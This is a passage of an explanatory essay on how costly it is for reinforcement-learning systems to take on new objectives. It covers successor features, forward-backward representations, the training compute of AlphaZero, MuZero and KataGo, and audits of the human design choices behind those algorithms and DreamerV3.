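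Suppose a robot moves between three rooms in a row: a workshop, a hall and a garden. Each room has a feature that is 1 when the robot spends a step there and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.5. The robot has stored two policies, one that goes left to the workshop and stays there and one that goes right to the garden and stays there. The table gives the successor features for making each first move from the hall and then following one of these policies. The last two columns give the values for two new objectives. One gives a reward of 3 for a step in the workshop and 2 for one in the garden, and the other gives a reward of 1 for a step in the hall.

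| First move | Policy afterwards | Workshop | Hall | Garden | Value for (3, 0, 2) | Value for (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Head left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Left | Head right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Stay | Head left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Stay | Head right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Head left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Head right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

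In the first row, the robot enters the workshop at once and stays, so the workshop feature is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. For the objective (3, 0, 2), the dot product is 2 × 3 = 6, the highest value in its column, so the robot goes left without further training.

For the objective (0, 1, 0), the best first move is to stay. The robot repeats the calculation at the next step and stays again, earning a total of 2. Neither stored policy would ever stay in the hall. Barreto and colleagues call this method generalised policy improvement. They prove that choosing the action with the highest value under any stored policy does at least as well as each of those policies, apart from errors in the estimates.

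It can still do badly. If the robot had stored only the policy of heading left, and it stood in the workshop with a new objective that paid only for the garden, every first move would have value 0. It would have no reason to go right, though the garden is two steps away. Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best policy for the new objective. If *w*ⱼ are the weights of the objectives for which the agent already has optimal policies, the loss is at most

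2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × the smallest distance between *w* and any *w*ⱼ + ε),

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature list and ε is now the error in the value estimates. An agent should therefore do well on objectives close to ones it has practised. But the factor in front is only 4 when γ is 0.5 and rises to 200 when γ is 0.99, so with long horizons the bound says little unless the objectives are very similar.

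In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect objects in four rooms and changed the objects' values every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks. With successor features, the agent earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary learning by reward. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. However, the researchers had given the arm features that measured the distance to all 12 targets, so the features could already express the objectives it had not practised.

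### One representation for all rewards

Forward-backward representations remove the need for people to supply the features. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) train two networks without rewards. One produces *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*), which summarises where the agent will go if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a policy labelled by the vector *z*. The other produces *B*(*s*′, *a*′), which summarises how an agent can reach the state-action pair (*s*′, *a*′). Training pushes the dot product of *F* and *B* towards the discounted amount of time that policy *z* will spend at (*s*′, *a*′), relative to how common that pair is in the training data.

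Given a reward *r*, the system averages *r* × *B* over its stored data to get *z*. The value of each action under policy *z* is then *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*, and policy *z* is defined to take the action with the highest value. If training is perfect, the policy therefore takes the best action according to its own true value function, which makes it optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that this works for every bounded reward, and that with imperfect training the loss is proportional to the error.

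This is the basis of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues a new reward in a familiar environment without further learning or planning. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) found that forward-backward methods reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on each reward when the training data were good.

More recent systems control complicated bodies. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained a model that makes a simulated humanoid follow motions, reach poses or maximise rewards on request, and it performs competitively with methods trained for each task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) brought similar abilities to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Such systems nearly eliminate retraining for the objectives they handle well.

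Their training may favour some objectives, though. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that forward-backward models with limited capacity and poor data tend to collapse to a few policies that perform badly. To prevent this, they steered training towards recordings of human movement. That presumably helps more with rewards for human-like motion than with equally achievable rewards for moving in ways that no person does. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues more generally that a designer who knows which objectives are likely should fit the features to them, because forward-backward features may not be the best ones for those objectives.

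### Rewards that the features cannot express

The span of a set of features is all the rewards that weighted sums of them can produce. Suppose the robot in the three-room example had only two features, one for being indoors and one for being in the garden. A reward of 1 for the workshop and 0 elsewhere would be outside the span. The closest fit gives 0.5 to each indoor room, so a robot in the hall would have no reason to move to the workshop.

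Forward-backward methods have the same limit, because they compress every reward into a list of *d* numbers. Touati and Ollivier note that the system treats any reward uncorrelated with *B* as zero, and that a small *d* blurs fine detail. In a maze with *d* = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. About 100 numbers were enough for navigation in the video game Ms. Pacman, where Touati and Ollivier considered only rewards that depend on the character's position.

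*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs a dimension *d* of at least the number of states times the number of actions. A maze with 100 squares and four moves would need 400 numbers, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. If *d* is smaller than this, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

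Training can also fail. In an environment with only three states, Zheng and colleagues found that the forward-backward algorithm still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. What *F* has to predict depends on policies that *F* itself determines, so the usual proof of convergence does not apply. Their simpler variant predicts the consequences of one fixed policy and then improves that policy once. It converged in the three-state example and beat the original in 8 of 10 benchmark domains, though several of the gains were very small. However, a single improvement may not be enough to find the best policy for a new reward.

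Adding features does not reliably solve the problem. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) raised *d* from 50 to 500 for a related method in a simulated maze, and its success rate fell from 74.3% to 9.2%. The usual way of choosing *z* minimises the average error in the reward, which can misrepresent the few states that matter most. When Tu and colleagues instead chose *z* so that high-reward states kept higher scores than low-reward ones, success at *d* = 500 rose to 79.6%. The adjustment took about a second and left the networks unchanged, so at least some failures on new rewards come from how *z* is chosen and not from what the networks have learned. But across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, average success with forward-backward features rose only from 40.8% to 44.8%.

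Some objectives, such as spreading time evenly over every room, are not sums of rewards for individual states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that even an exact forward-backward representation may lack the best policy for such an objective. A planner with a model of the rooms could still pursue it.

All of this also assumes a fixed environment. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods of this type could adapt to new rewards on one grid, but their performance collapsed when training included several rearrangements of it. Adding a network that estimated the current environment's dynamics restored performance. The researchers also combined the approach with meta-training, in which a system practises adapting to many tasks,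 and the combined system could handle some rewards outside its training set.

### Large networks

The theorems are of little direct use for understanding large networks such as language models. Their proofs assume a finite table of states, known features or a measurable training error. A large network develops its own features during training, and nobody can list the objectives that those features can express. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that bounds the loss on a new reward by the error in the successor features, but that error is hard to measure in any large environment.

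Worst-case errors are also a poor guide to typical ones. Zheng and colleagues show that some rewards produce huge errors, but not that anyone would want an agent to pursue those rewards. A network that succeeds on a few hundred rewards that researchers chose might still do worse on unusual ones. These theorems also don't predict how much further training it would take to repair a failure.

### When sharing pays

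Whether shared training is worthwhile depends on how many objectives it will serve. Let *P* be the fixed cost of the shared training, *R* the cost of training for one objective from scratch, and *A* the cost of adapting the shared system to one objective. For *N* objectives, separate training costs *N* × *R* and sharing costs *P* + *N* × *A*. The two are equal at

*N*\* = *P* / (*R* − *A*).

If *A* is as large as *R* or larger, sharing never pays.

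In reward-free exploration, adapting to a new reward takes no further episodes, so if we count only experience, *A* = 0 and *N*\* = *P*/*R*. This is about *S* objectives by Jin and colleagues' lower bound and about *S* × *H*³ by the guarantee for their algorithm. With *S* = 1,000 states and *H* = 20 steps, the break-even point is between 1,000 and 8 million objectives, ignoring constants and logarithms. A designer with ten objectives would fall far short of that, but both bounds assume the worst possible environment and an agent that must be ready for every reward.

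The comparison is fair only if both approaches reach the same level of skill. Suppose shared training takes 1,000 hours of computation and, for each objective, training from scratch takes 50 hours and adaptation takes 10. Sharing then breaks even at 25 objectives. If the shared system reaches only 85% of the required performance, and closing the gap takes another 35 hours per objective, adaptation takes 45 hours and the break-even point rises to 200 objectives.

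When *R* or *A* differs between objectives, sharing breaks even once the savings *R* − *A* for each objective add up to *P*. This total can hide the differences that matter most for the strong thesis. Two equally hard objectives might each take 50 hours to learn from scratch, while adapting the shared system takes 1 hour for one and 49 for the other. The shared system would then heavily favour the first objective, but anyone willing to train from scratch could avoid that difference.

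## Training runs from scratch: what AlphaZero and MuZero spent on each game

The simplest way to handle a new objective is to train from scratch, and DeepMind's game-playing programs are the best-documented examples. AlphaZero learns a board game by playing against itself, starting from random moves with no knowledge beyond the rules. A later program, MuZero, learns without access to the rules during its search. DeepMind published details of much of the hardware and many of the training times, so we can estimate how much computing several of these runs used.

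### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero has a single neural network that supplies both a policy and a value function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the program improves both by repeating a loop:

1. The network takes a position and gives a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
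2. A search runs 800 simulations from that position. Each simulation follows a line of play, adds a new position at the end of it, and uses the network's value for that position to update the moves that led there.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search visited most. It plays both sides until the game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *v* comes closer to *z*, and *p* comes closer to π, the share of visits that each move received. The next games use the adjusted network.

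During a simulation, the search has to balance moves that look good against moves it has barely tried. The chess program that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained with this loop follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + 1.5 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average value found for the move so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of visits to the position and *n* is the number of visits to the move. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has an average value of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, so it scores about 0.32. Move B has an average value of 0.1, a probability of 0.3 and 10 visits, so it scores about 0.51. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average value. As B collects visits, its bonus shrinks and its score depends more on its average value.

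AlphaZero's training minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + a small penalty on large network weights,

where the sum runs over the moves. If the network estimated 0.4 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.36. If the search gave two moves 80% and 20% of its visits and the network had given them 50% each, the second term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of about 0.50 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The network therefore learns to produce immediately what previously took 800 simulations, a form of amortisation. The next search starts from better guesses and can look further.

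Search still improves play after training. Braun's trained network has an Elo rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means an expected score of about 91%.

The objective affects training only through the scoring of finished games. A programmer could make getting checkmated the goal of chess by swapping the +1 for a win and the −1 for a loss. This would take almost no human work, but it would require a complete new training run unless the old network could be reused in some way.

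### What the board games cost

Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, with nearly identical settings. Each run lasted 700,000 training steps and used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games. Multiplying the number of these chips by the hours they ran gives the compute used for self-play, in TPU-hours. Another 64 newer chips trained the networks, which raises the number of chips by a little over 1%.

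| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| Games of self-play (millions) | 44 | 24 | 21 |
| Self-play cost (TPU-hours) | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| Cost per game played (TPU-seconds) | 3.7 | 9 | 29 |
| Hours to overtake an earlier program | 4 | under 2 | 8 |

Training on Go took nearly four times as much computation as training on chess, with fewer than half as many games, because each game took about eight times as much. A Go board has 361 points, compared with 64 squares in chess, and Go games last longer. These are features of the environment, so a different objective on the same Go board would presumably take a similar amount of computation per game, unless it made games much longer or shorter.

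The totals also don't measure how much training a given level of skill takes, since every run had the same number of steps. The last row of the table comes closer, giving the time AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi (Japanese chess) and an early version of AlphaGo in Go. Shogi is more complex than chess, yet AlphaZero overtook the best shogi program in half the time it needed in chess. One likely reason is that shogi programs were less developed. Computers had beaten the human world champion at chess in 1997 but had only recently beaten shogi champions. The hours therefore depend on the strength of the opponent as well as the difficulty of the game, and there is no separate measure of difficulty.

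The compute used to learn the same game also varied between runs. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) again reported training times of 9 hours for chess and 12 for shogi, but 13 days for Go. With 5,000 TPUs, the Go run comes to 1.56 million TPU-hours, about nine times the earlier figure for the same number of steps. The later run overtook the early AlphaGo after 74,000 steps instead of 165,000, but reaching that point took 30 hours instead of 8. Presumably it played far more games between steps.

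It is unclear how much the extra computation improved play. The first version won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, and the later one won 61% of its games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for 700,000 steps, though the time limits differed. Go took about 4 times as much computation as chess by the first set of figures and about 35 times as much by the second. These figures depend so much on how researchers set up a run that we can't tell whether retraining for one of the games takes extra computation.

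The evidence that the procedure works is much better. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It also won 91% of its games against Elmo. Silver and colleagues repeated the training and got similar performance in every independent run, so the results didn't depend on a lucky training run.

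### MuZero's model depends on the objective

AlphaZero's search uses a perfect simulator of the game, which people have to write. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned model in three parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third gives a policy and a value for any hidden state. The search can then run entirely on hidden states.

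To train the model, the researchers applied it to five successive actions from recorded play. At each step they compared its predictions with the reward that followed, the policy the search had found, and the later score or result. The training did not require a hidden state to match the actual board or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

The planner with a replaceable objective keeps its world model when its goal changes, but MuZero's model depends on the objective it was trained on. Training doesn't push MuZero to represent anything that never affects the score, just as the robot that learned to sort by shape ignored colour. A new objective might therefore require a new model as well as a new policy and value function. AlphaZero's simulator would still be correct under the new objective.

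We don't know how much of MuZero's model would remain useful under a new objective, because Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test this. The amount probably varies by game. Winning at Go depends on almost every stone, so a model trained to predict the winner should retain most of the board position. In a shooting game, the model could leave out much of the scenery.

In return, MuZero works in many more environments. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. For each board game it used 1,000 third-generation TPUs for self-play and 16 for training, but the researchers give no training times, so the TPU-hours can't be calculated. For each of 57 Atari games it used 32 TPUs for play and 8 for training over 12 hours, which is 480 TPU-hours per game, or 27,360 for all 57. That total is lower than AlphaZero's for chess, but the chips were two generations newer and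 MuZero ran only 50 simulations per move in the Atari games.

### The same budget, very different scores

MuZero trained for the same amount on every Atari game, so its scores show how much skill that amount of training produced in each. Its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. In a few games it learned almost nothing. The table compares MuZero with Ape-X and R2D2, two earlier programs that learn without planning.

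| Game | Human tester | Ape-X | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 11,255 | 42,282 | 243,401 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,500 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 1,813 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A program that begins by acting at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. The human tester did not have this problem, but people already know what keys and ladders are for.

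These failures would count against the strong thesis if the goals themselves required the extra training. MuZero needed far more training to score points in Montezuma's Revenge than in Ms. Pac-Man, and judging by the human scores, the game doesn't seem that much harder. But Ape-X and R2D2 both scored about 2,000 or more in Montezuma's Revenge and did better than the tester in Venture, so in at least those two games, much of the extra training was due to MuZero and not to the goal. Pitfall is a better candidate for a goal that requires extra training, because all three programs failed at it. In 2020, however, another DeepMind program, Agent57, exceeded the human benchmark in all 57 games.

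MuZero's failures are only weak evidence against the thesis, because other programs did better. They matter more for forecasts about a particular algorithm. MuZero did well at most games but not all of them, because its performance depended on how often a game gives a reward, which has little to do with how much skill the game requires.

### How far the cost has fallen

Later programs reached high levels of play with much less computation. KataGo, a Go program that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, trained for 19 days on about 27 V100 graphics processors, or about 12,300 GPU-hours. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had used about 50 times as much. (Wu puts AlphaZero's own Go run at 41 TPU-years, about 360,000 TPU-hours, which lies between DeepMind's two figures.)

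To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed techniques one at a time in two-day runs and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength:

- Four techniques that could apply to other games speeded up training by factors of 1.25 to 1.6 each, which multiply to about 3.6.
- Two techniques specific to Go gave factors of 1.55 and 1.65, which multiply to about 2.6.

Together, the techniques account for a factor of about 9. Wu thinks this is an underestimate because several of them were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Wu also attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

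The factor of 1.65 came from training the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, as well as who would win. A network trained only on who won needs many games to correct a misjudgment about one corner, because the result doesn't show where the mistake was. Comparing predicted ownership with actual ownership shows this directly. Wu expects the same method to help whenever an outcome is made up of separate parts. If so, an objective that breaks into parts will need less training than one that doesn't, even when the two are equally hard to achieve. This is a more plausible source of goal-specific differences in training than anything in AlphaZero's totals, though nobody has tested it with pairs of equally hard objectives.

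Even one of the general techniques may help only in some games. KataGo searches a minority of moves deeply and plays the rest quickly, which finishes more games for the same computation and improved training efficiency in Go by a factor of 1.37. When Braun tried a similar scheme in chess, the quick moves took 43% of the search work, but their positions were not used as main training examples. He found no sign that the additional games made up for this. Chess games are shorter than Go games, so there were already plenty of game results to train on.

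Braun's final program trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. AlphaZero used 45,000 TPU-hours for chess, about 94 times as many. GPU-hours and TPU-hours are only roughly comparable. According to DeepMind (2018), a first-generation TPU runs a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card of the time. The ratio also doesn't measure the saving at equal skill, because the two programs never played each other and Braun tested his against Stockfish with a fixed and fairly small amount of search.

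The computation needed to reach a given strength fell, but the KataGo project used more in total to become stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as many as the first run.

The amount of experience required has fallen even further than the computation. MuZero's main Atari runs used 20 billion frames of each game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A second version that re-examined old games with its latest network used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and its median score was 731% of the human tester's. In 2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, presented EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109% on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play in each. One of its changes to MuZero was to train the predicted hidden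 states to match those computed from the frames that followed, whatever the reward. EfficientZero's model therefore depends less on the objective than MuZero's does.

Training a strong Go network also takes less human work than it used to. In *AutoGo*, a 2026 code project, Eric Jang reports that his best network wins 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo. He had the AI model Claude run the experiments while he gave feedback. In *Eric Jang*, a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a team of DeepMind researchers and millions of dollars. The project includes a training loop that uses only self-play, but Jang does not say that this loop produced his best network, so the comparison with runs from scratch may not be exact. He also relied on methods that other people had developed and published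 over the previous ten years.

### Changing the rules of chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to study nine variants of chess. Most of the variants change the environment, for example by banning castling or letting players capture their own pieces. One changes only the scoring, so it tests a changed objective more closely than a switch from chess to Go does. It gives the win to the player who forces stalemate, which is a draw in ordinary chess. Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move and is not in check.

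The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of the nine chess variants. It learned strong play in all of them but valued the pieces differently in different variants, so a small change to the rules can change heuristics as basic as how much a rook is worth. The researchers wanted to know which variants would make good games for people, so they weren't measuring how much compute each one took to learn. If each run had used as much compute as the original chess run, the nine together would have taken 405,000 TPU-hours. Much of that would have gone on relearning things the variants share with ordinary chess, especially in the stalemate variant, where every move has the same effect as before. Experiments that transfer a network's weights from one game to another can measure how much of this work is avoidable.

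KataGo avoids retraining for one family of objectives. In Go, the player who moves second receives bonus points, called komi, as compensation. Changing the komi changes which final positions count as wins but not which moves are legal. Wu varied the komi during training and gave it to the network as an input, along with several details of the rules, so one network can play under all of these variations. This works because the designer knew in advance how the objective would vary and could describe the variation with a single number.

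### Exact scores and cheap practice

The successes with board games and chess variants are not fully independent evidence, because all of these games have two players who take turns on a grid and can see the whole position. The neural network's design suits grids, and the search assumes that nothing is hidden. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games such as poker, where players have hidden cards. The Atari games add variety, but they are also where the failures appeared. The reply needs a premise that covers more or less any tractable objective, a much larger set than these games.

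Practice in these games is also very fast. AlphaZero's chess run completed about 1,360 games a second. If each attempt at an objective took a day in the physical world, 1,000 robots would need about 120 years to match the run's 44 million games. EfficientZero's results suggest that far fewer attempts can be enough, at least for simple video games.

Each of these programs also received an exact score from its game. The rules of chess determine who has won, and an Atari game displays its points. For an objective such as running a factory well or writing a useful report, someone has to decide what counts as success and find a way to measure it millions of times. The training figures above don't include that work, and the amount of it could differ greatly between two objectives that are equally hard to achieve.

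## Audits of the human engineering behind one algorithm for many domains

DeepMind presented AlphaZero and MuZero as general algorithms, but its researchers made some choices for particular games, such as how the network would receive the board and how much the program would explore. Someone auditing a learning algorithm lists such choices and asks how much of its success they explain. If every new objective called for new choices, some of the generality would come from the engineers, and their work would count as part of the effort of retraining.

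### What people gave AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge they used:

- The network's inputs and outputs have the shape of the board's grid.
- The search uses the exact rules to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it.
- The rules also determine some of the details of the inputs, such as castling rights, and the kinds of move in the outputs.
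- The typical number of legal moves sets the exploration noise.
- Chess and shogi games that pass a maximum length count as draws.

The input is a stack of planes, which are grids the size of the board. In chess, one plane marks the squares that hold a player's pawns, another marks the knights, and so on. Each position takes 14 planes, with six for each player's pieces and two for repetitions. The network receives 112 planes for the latest eight positions, plus seven for facts such as castling rights.

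| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes for each of 8 positions | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| Additional planes | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Total input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves in the output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Exploration noise setting | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The noise randomly changes the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. A smaller setting concentrates the noise on fewer moves. The three settings roughly follow one rule, 10 divided by the typical number of legal moves. This gives about 0.29 for chess, with 35 moves, and about 0.028 for Go, with 362.

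The move encoding for chess appears carefully designed, with 56 planes for moves in straight lines, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promotions to pieces other than a queen. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of all possible moves for chess and shogi. Training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost identical. A test like this is more useful than a long list of design choices because it measures how much one choice contributed. They report no similar test of the grid-shaped network or the tree search.

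Both of those came from Go, as did the other search settings, which an automatic tuning method had chosen for AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues argue that the network design suits Go better than chess or shogi. In Go, a local pattern means much the same wherever it occurs, whereas a chess queen can cross the whole board in one move and pawns behave differently on different ranks. The design's success in the other two games is therefore some evidence of generality. The researchers also removed a technique that used Go's symmetry to train AlphaGo Zero on eight rotated and reflected copies of every position.

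Nearly everything on the list describes the environment. If the goal of chess became getting checkmated, the planes, the moves and the noise could all stay the same. The maximum game length is an exception, because if the objective were to make a game last as long as possible, the limit would cut off the games the program most needed to learn from, and someone would have to change it.

### MuZero's two sets of settings

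Schrittwieser and colleagues kept most of AlphaZero's choices for board games but changed several for Atari, where they used the new set for all 57 games.

| | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| History in the input | 8 positions (100 in chess) | 32 frames and 32 actions |
| Discount per step | 1 | 0.997 |
| Target for the value | Final result | Next 10 rewards plus a later estimate |
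| Measure of error in the value | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Stored experience | 1 million games | 125,000 sequences of 200 moves |

Some of these differences probably matter little. The researchers reduced the number of simulations to speed up their experiments, and the trained program's Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Other differences deal with the size of the rewards, which varies widely between Atari games. The search needs values on a common scale. Each game's maximum score could have provided one, but someone would have had to supply it for every game. MuZero instead rescales values using the lowest and highest values it has found so far in the search.

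The history setting shows how an objective can require human work. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero receives a count of these moves as an input, but MuZero doesn't. A history of eight positions wouldn't reveal the count, so the researchers extended MuZero's history to 100. An objective such as winning without ever moving the same knight twice would need an even longer history, because more training can't make up for information missing from the inputs.

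The discount affects the objective directly. At 0.997 per step, a reward loses half its weight every 231 steps, so one that is 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. The program therefore learns to prefer quick points to a higher total that comes later. Even if two objectives were equally hard, this setting would favour the one with earlier rewards.

In *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained over 250,000 agents in five simulated control environments to compare more than 50 design choices. They found that the discount factor was among the most important settings and recommended tuning it for each environment. The environments differ in both the simulated body and the reward, so the study doesn't show how much of the tuning a new objective alone would require.

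### Marcus's critique

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) disagrees in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He attributes a system's abilities to built-in algorithms, built-in knowledge, built-in ways of representing information, and experience. A true blank slate would have little more than experience and a minimal learning rule. AlphaZero also has tree search, the rules of each game and convolution, a network design that looks for the same patterns everywhere on the board. Marcus argues that the team's own knowledge mattered too, and the AlphaGo Zero paper's co-authors included a four-time European Go champion.

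DeepMind's earlier Atari program had no tree search and no game rules. Marcus suspects that the researchers tried it on Go and did not report the failure. He has no direct evidence for this, but if the Atari program couldn't have mastered Go, he seems right to conclude that AlphaZero owes part of its strength to the added tree search and game rules. He also raises the problem of changed objectives. A person who plays Go can work out how to lose territory on purpose, while AlphaZero might need training from scratch to play for a loss.

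Marcus predicted that a program for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than a program for either alone. MuZero, which appeared the following year, partly confirmed this by combining tree search with a learned model and methods for handling rewards of very different sizes. But its search no longer used the rules, so in that respect the more general program contained less knowledge of any particular game.

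A common reply to critiques like this is that the built-in choices are small and that people make them only once. For example, if developing and tuning an algorithm takes 50 times as much computation as one training run, and the algorithm then serves 1,000 objectives, development adds only 5% to the computation for each. This reply depends on the same choices working for all 1,000 objectives. AlphaZero's search settings carried over to two further games almost unchanged, but MuZero needed a second set for Atari.

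The claim that the choices are small is harder to defend. Convolution is a single item on a list, but Marcus says he would be astonished if a version without it, or something like it, learned Go as well in comparable time. A large contribution from built-in structure would refute the blank slate but not the orthogonality thesis, which does not require a mind to start out empty. It would count against the strong thesis only if the structure that efficient learners need helped much more with some goals than with others that are equally hard, and Marcus doesn't argue that it does.

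### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tried to eliminate domain-specific choices. They note that adjusting an algorithm's settings to move it from video games to robotics normally takes a lot of expertise and computation. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, used a single configuration for more than 150 tasks in eight domains. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

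DreamerV3 trains three networks at once. A world model learns to predict the agent's observations and rewards. A critic, or value function, estimates later rewards. An actor, or policy, learns to choose actions by training on short sequences that the world model predicts. When acting, the agent follows the actor without searching ahead.

To make one configuration work, the researchers replaced settings that people would normally adjust with rules that adapt to the data. For example, rewards might be around 1 in one game and around 1,000,000 in another. Before the network predicts a quantity *x* of this kind, the algorithm transforms it to

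symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) × ln(|*x*| + 1).

The logarithmic transform turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000,000 into 13.8, so the network never has to produce huge numbers. To help with exploration, the algorithm also measures the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of total rewards and divides the rewards by that range if it is greater than 1. A fixed bonus for varied behaviour then has roughly the same influence whether a game awards single points or thousands.

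DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation, and matched a specially tuned algorithm on a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Each DreamerV3 agent trained on a single A100 graphics processor. EfficientZero did better when agents could play each Atari game for only two hours, although it used a more complex method and restarted levels early. Tuning doesn't always help. Hafner and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with one fixed configuration, and it matched the published score of a heavily tuned version on the randomly generated games.

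The hardest test was Minecraft, where an agent has to collect wood, make tools and mine iron before it can reach a diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The researchers used the default settings, partly because tuning on such long runs would have been difficult. An earlier system had used 720 processors for nine days, as well as recordings of human play. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, after nine days of training on one processor. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally.

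People still shaped the Minecraft task. Breaking a block normally means holding down a key for a long time, which an agent that acts partly at random rarely does, so the researchers changed the block-breaking setting, following earlier work. The task also gives rewards along a sequence of 12 items that ends with the diamond. DreamerV3's discount is 0.997, so a reward 20 minutes away counts for less than 10⁻³⁰ of an immediate one. If only the diamond had earned a reward, the agent would have had almost nothing to learn from. Someone who knew the game had to choose the intermediate items, which would be much harder to do for an objective without obvious stages.

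The fixed configuration also changed over time. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) uses settings from the first version of DreamerV3, which give one part of the world model's training a weight of 0.5. Hafner and colleagues later used 1. When they removed techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, each was critical for some tasks and irrelevant to others. This suggests that the configuration combines solutions to problems that arose in different domains. It still saves later users the work of solving them. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) reuses nearly all the settings and applies one configuration to 20 simulated control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks.

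In one test, DreamerV3 performed much worse when its world model could no longer learn from reconstructing the agent's observations. Learning from reconstruction mattered more than learning from rewards. DreamerV3's model should therefore keep more information that is irrelevant to the current score than MuZero's does, and be more useful when the objective changes. The researchers suggest pretraining such models without rewards, but they trained a new agent for each task.

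### Which domains enter the audit

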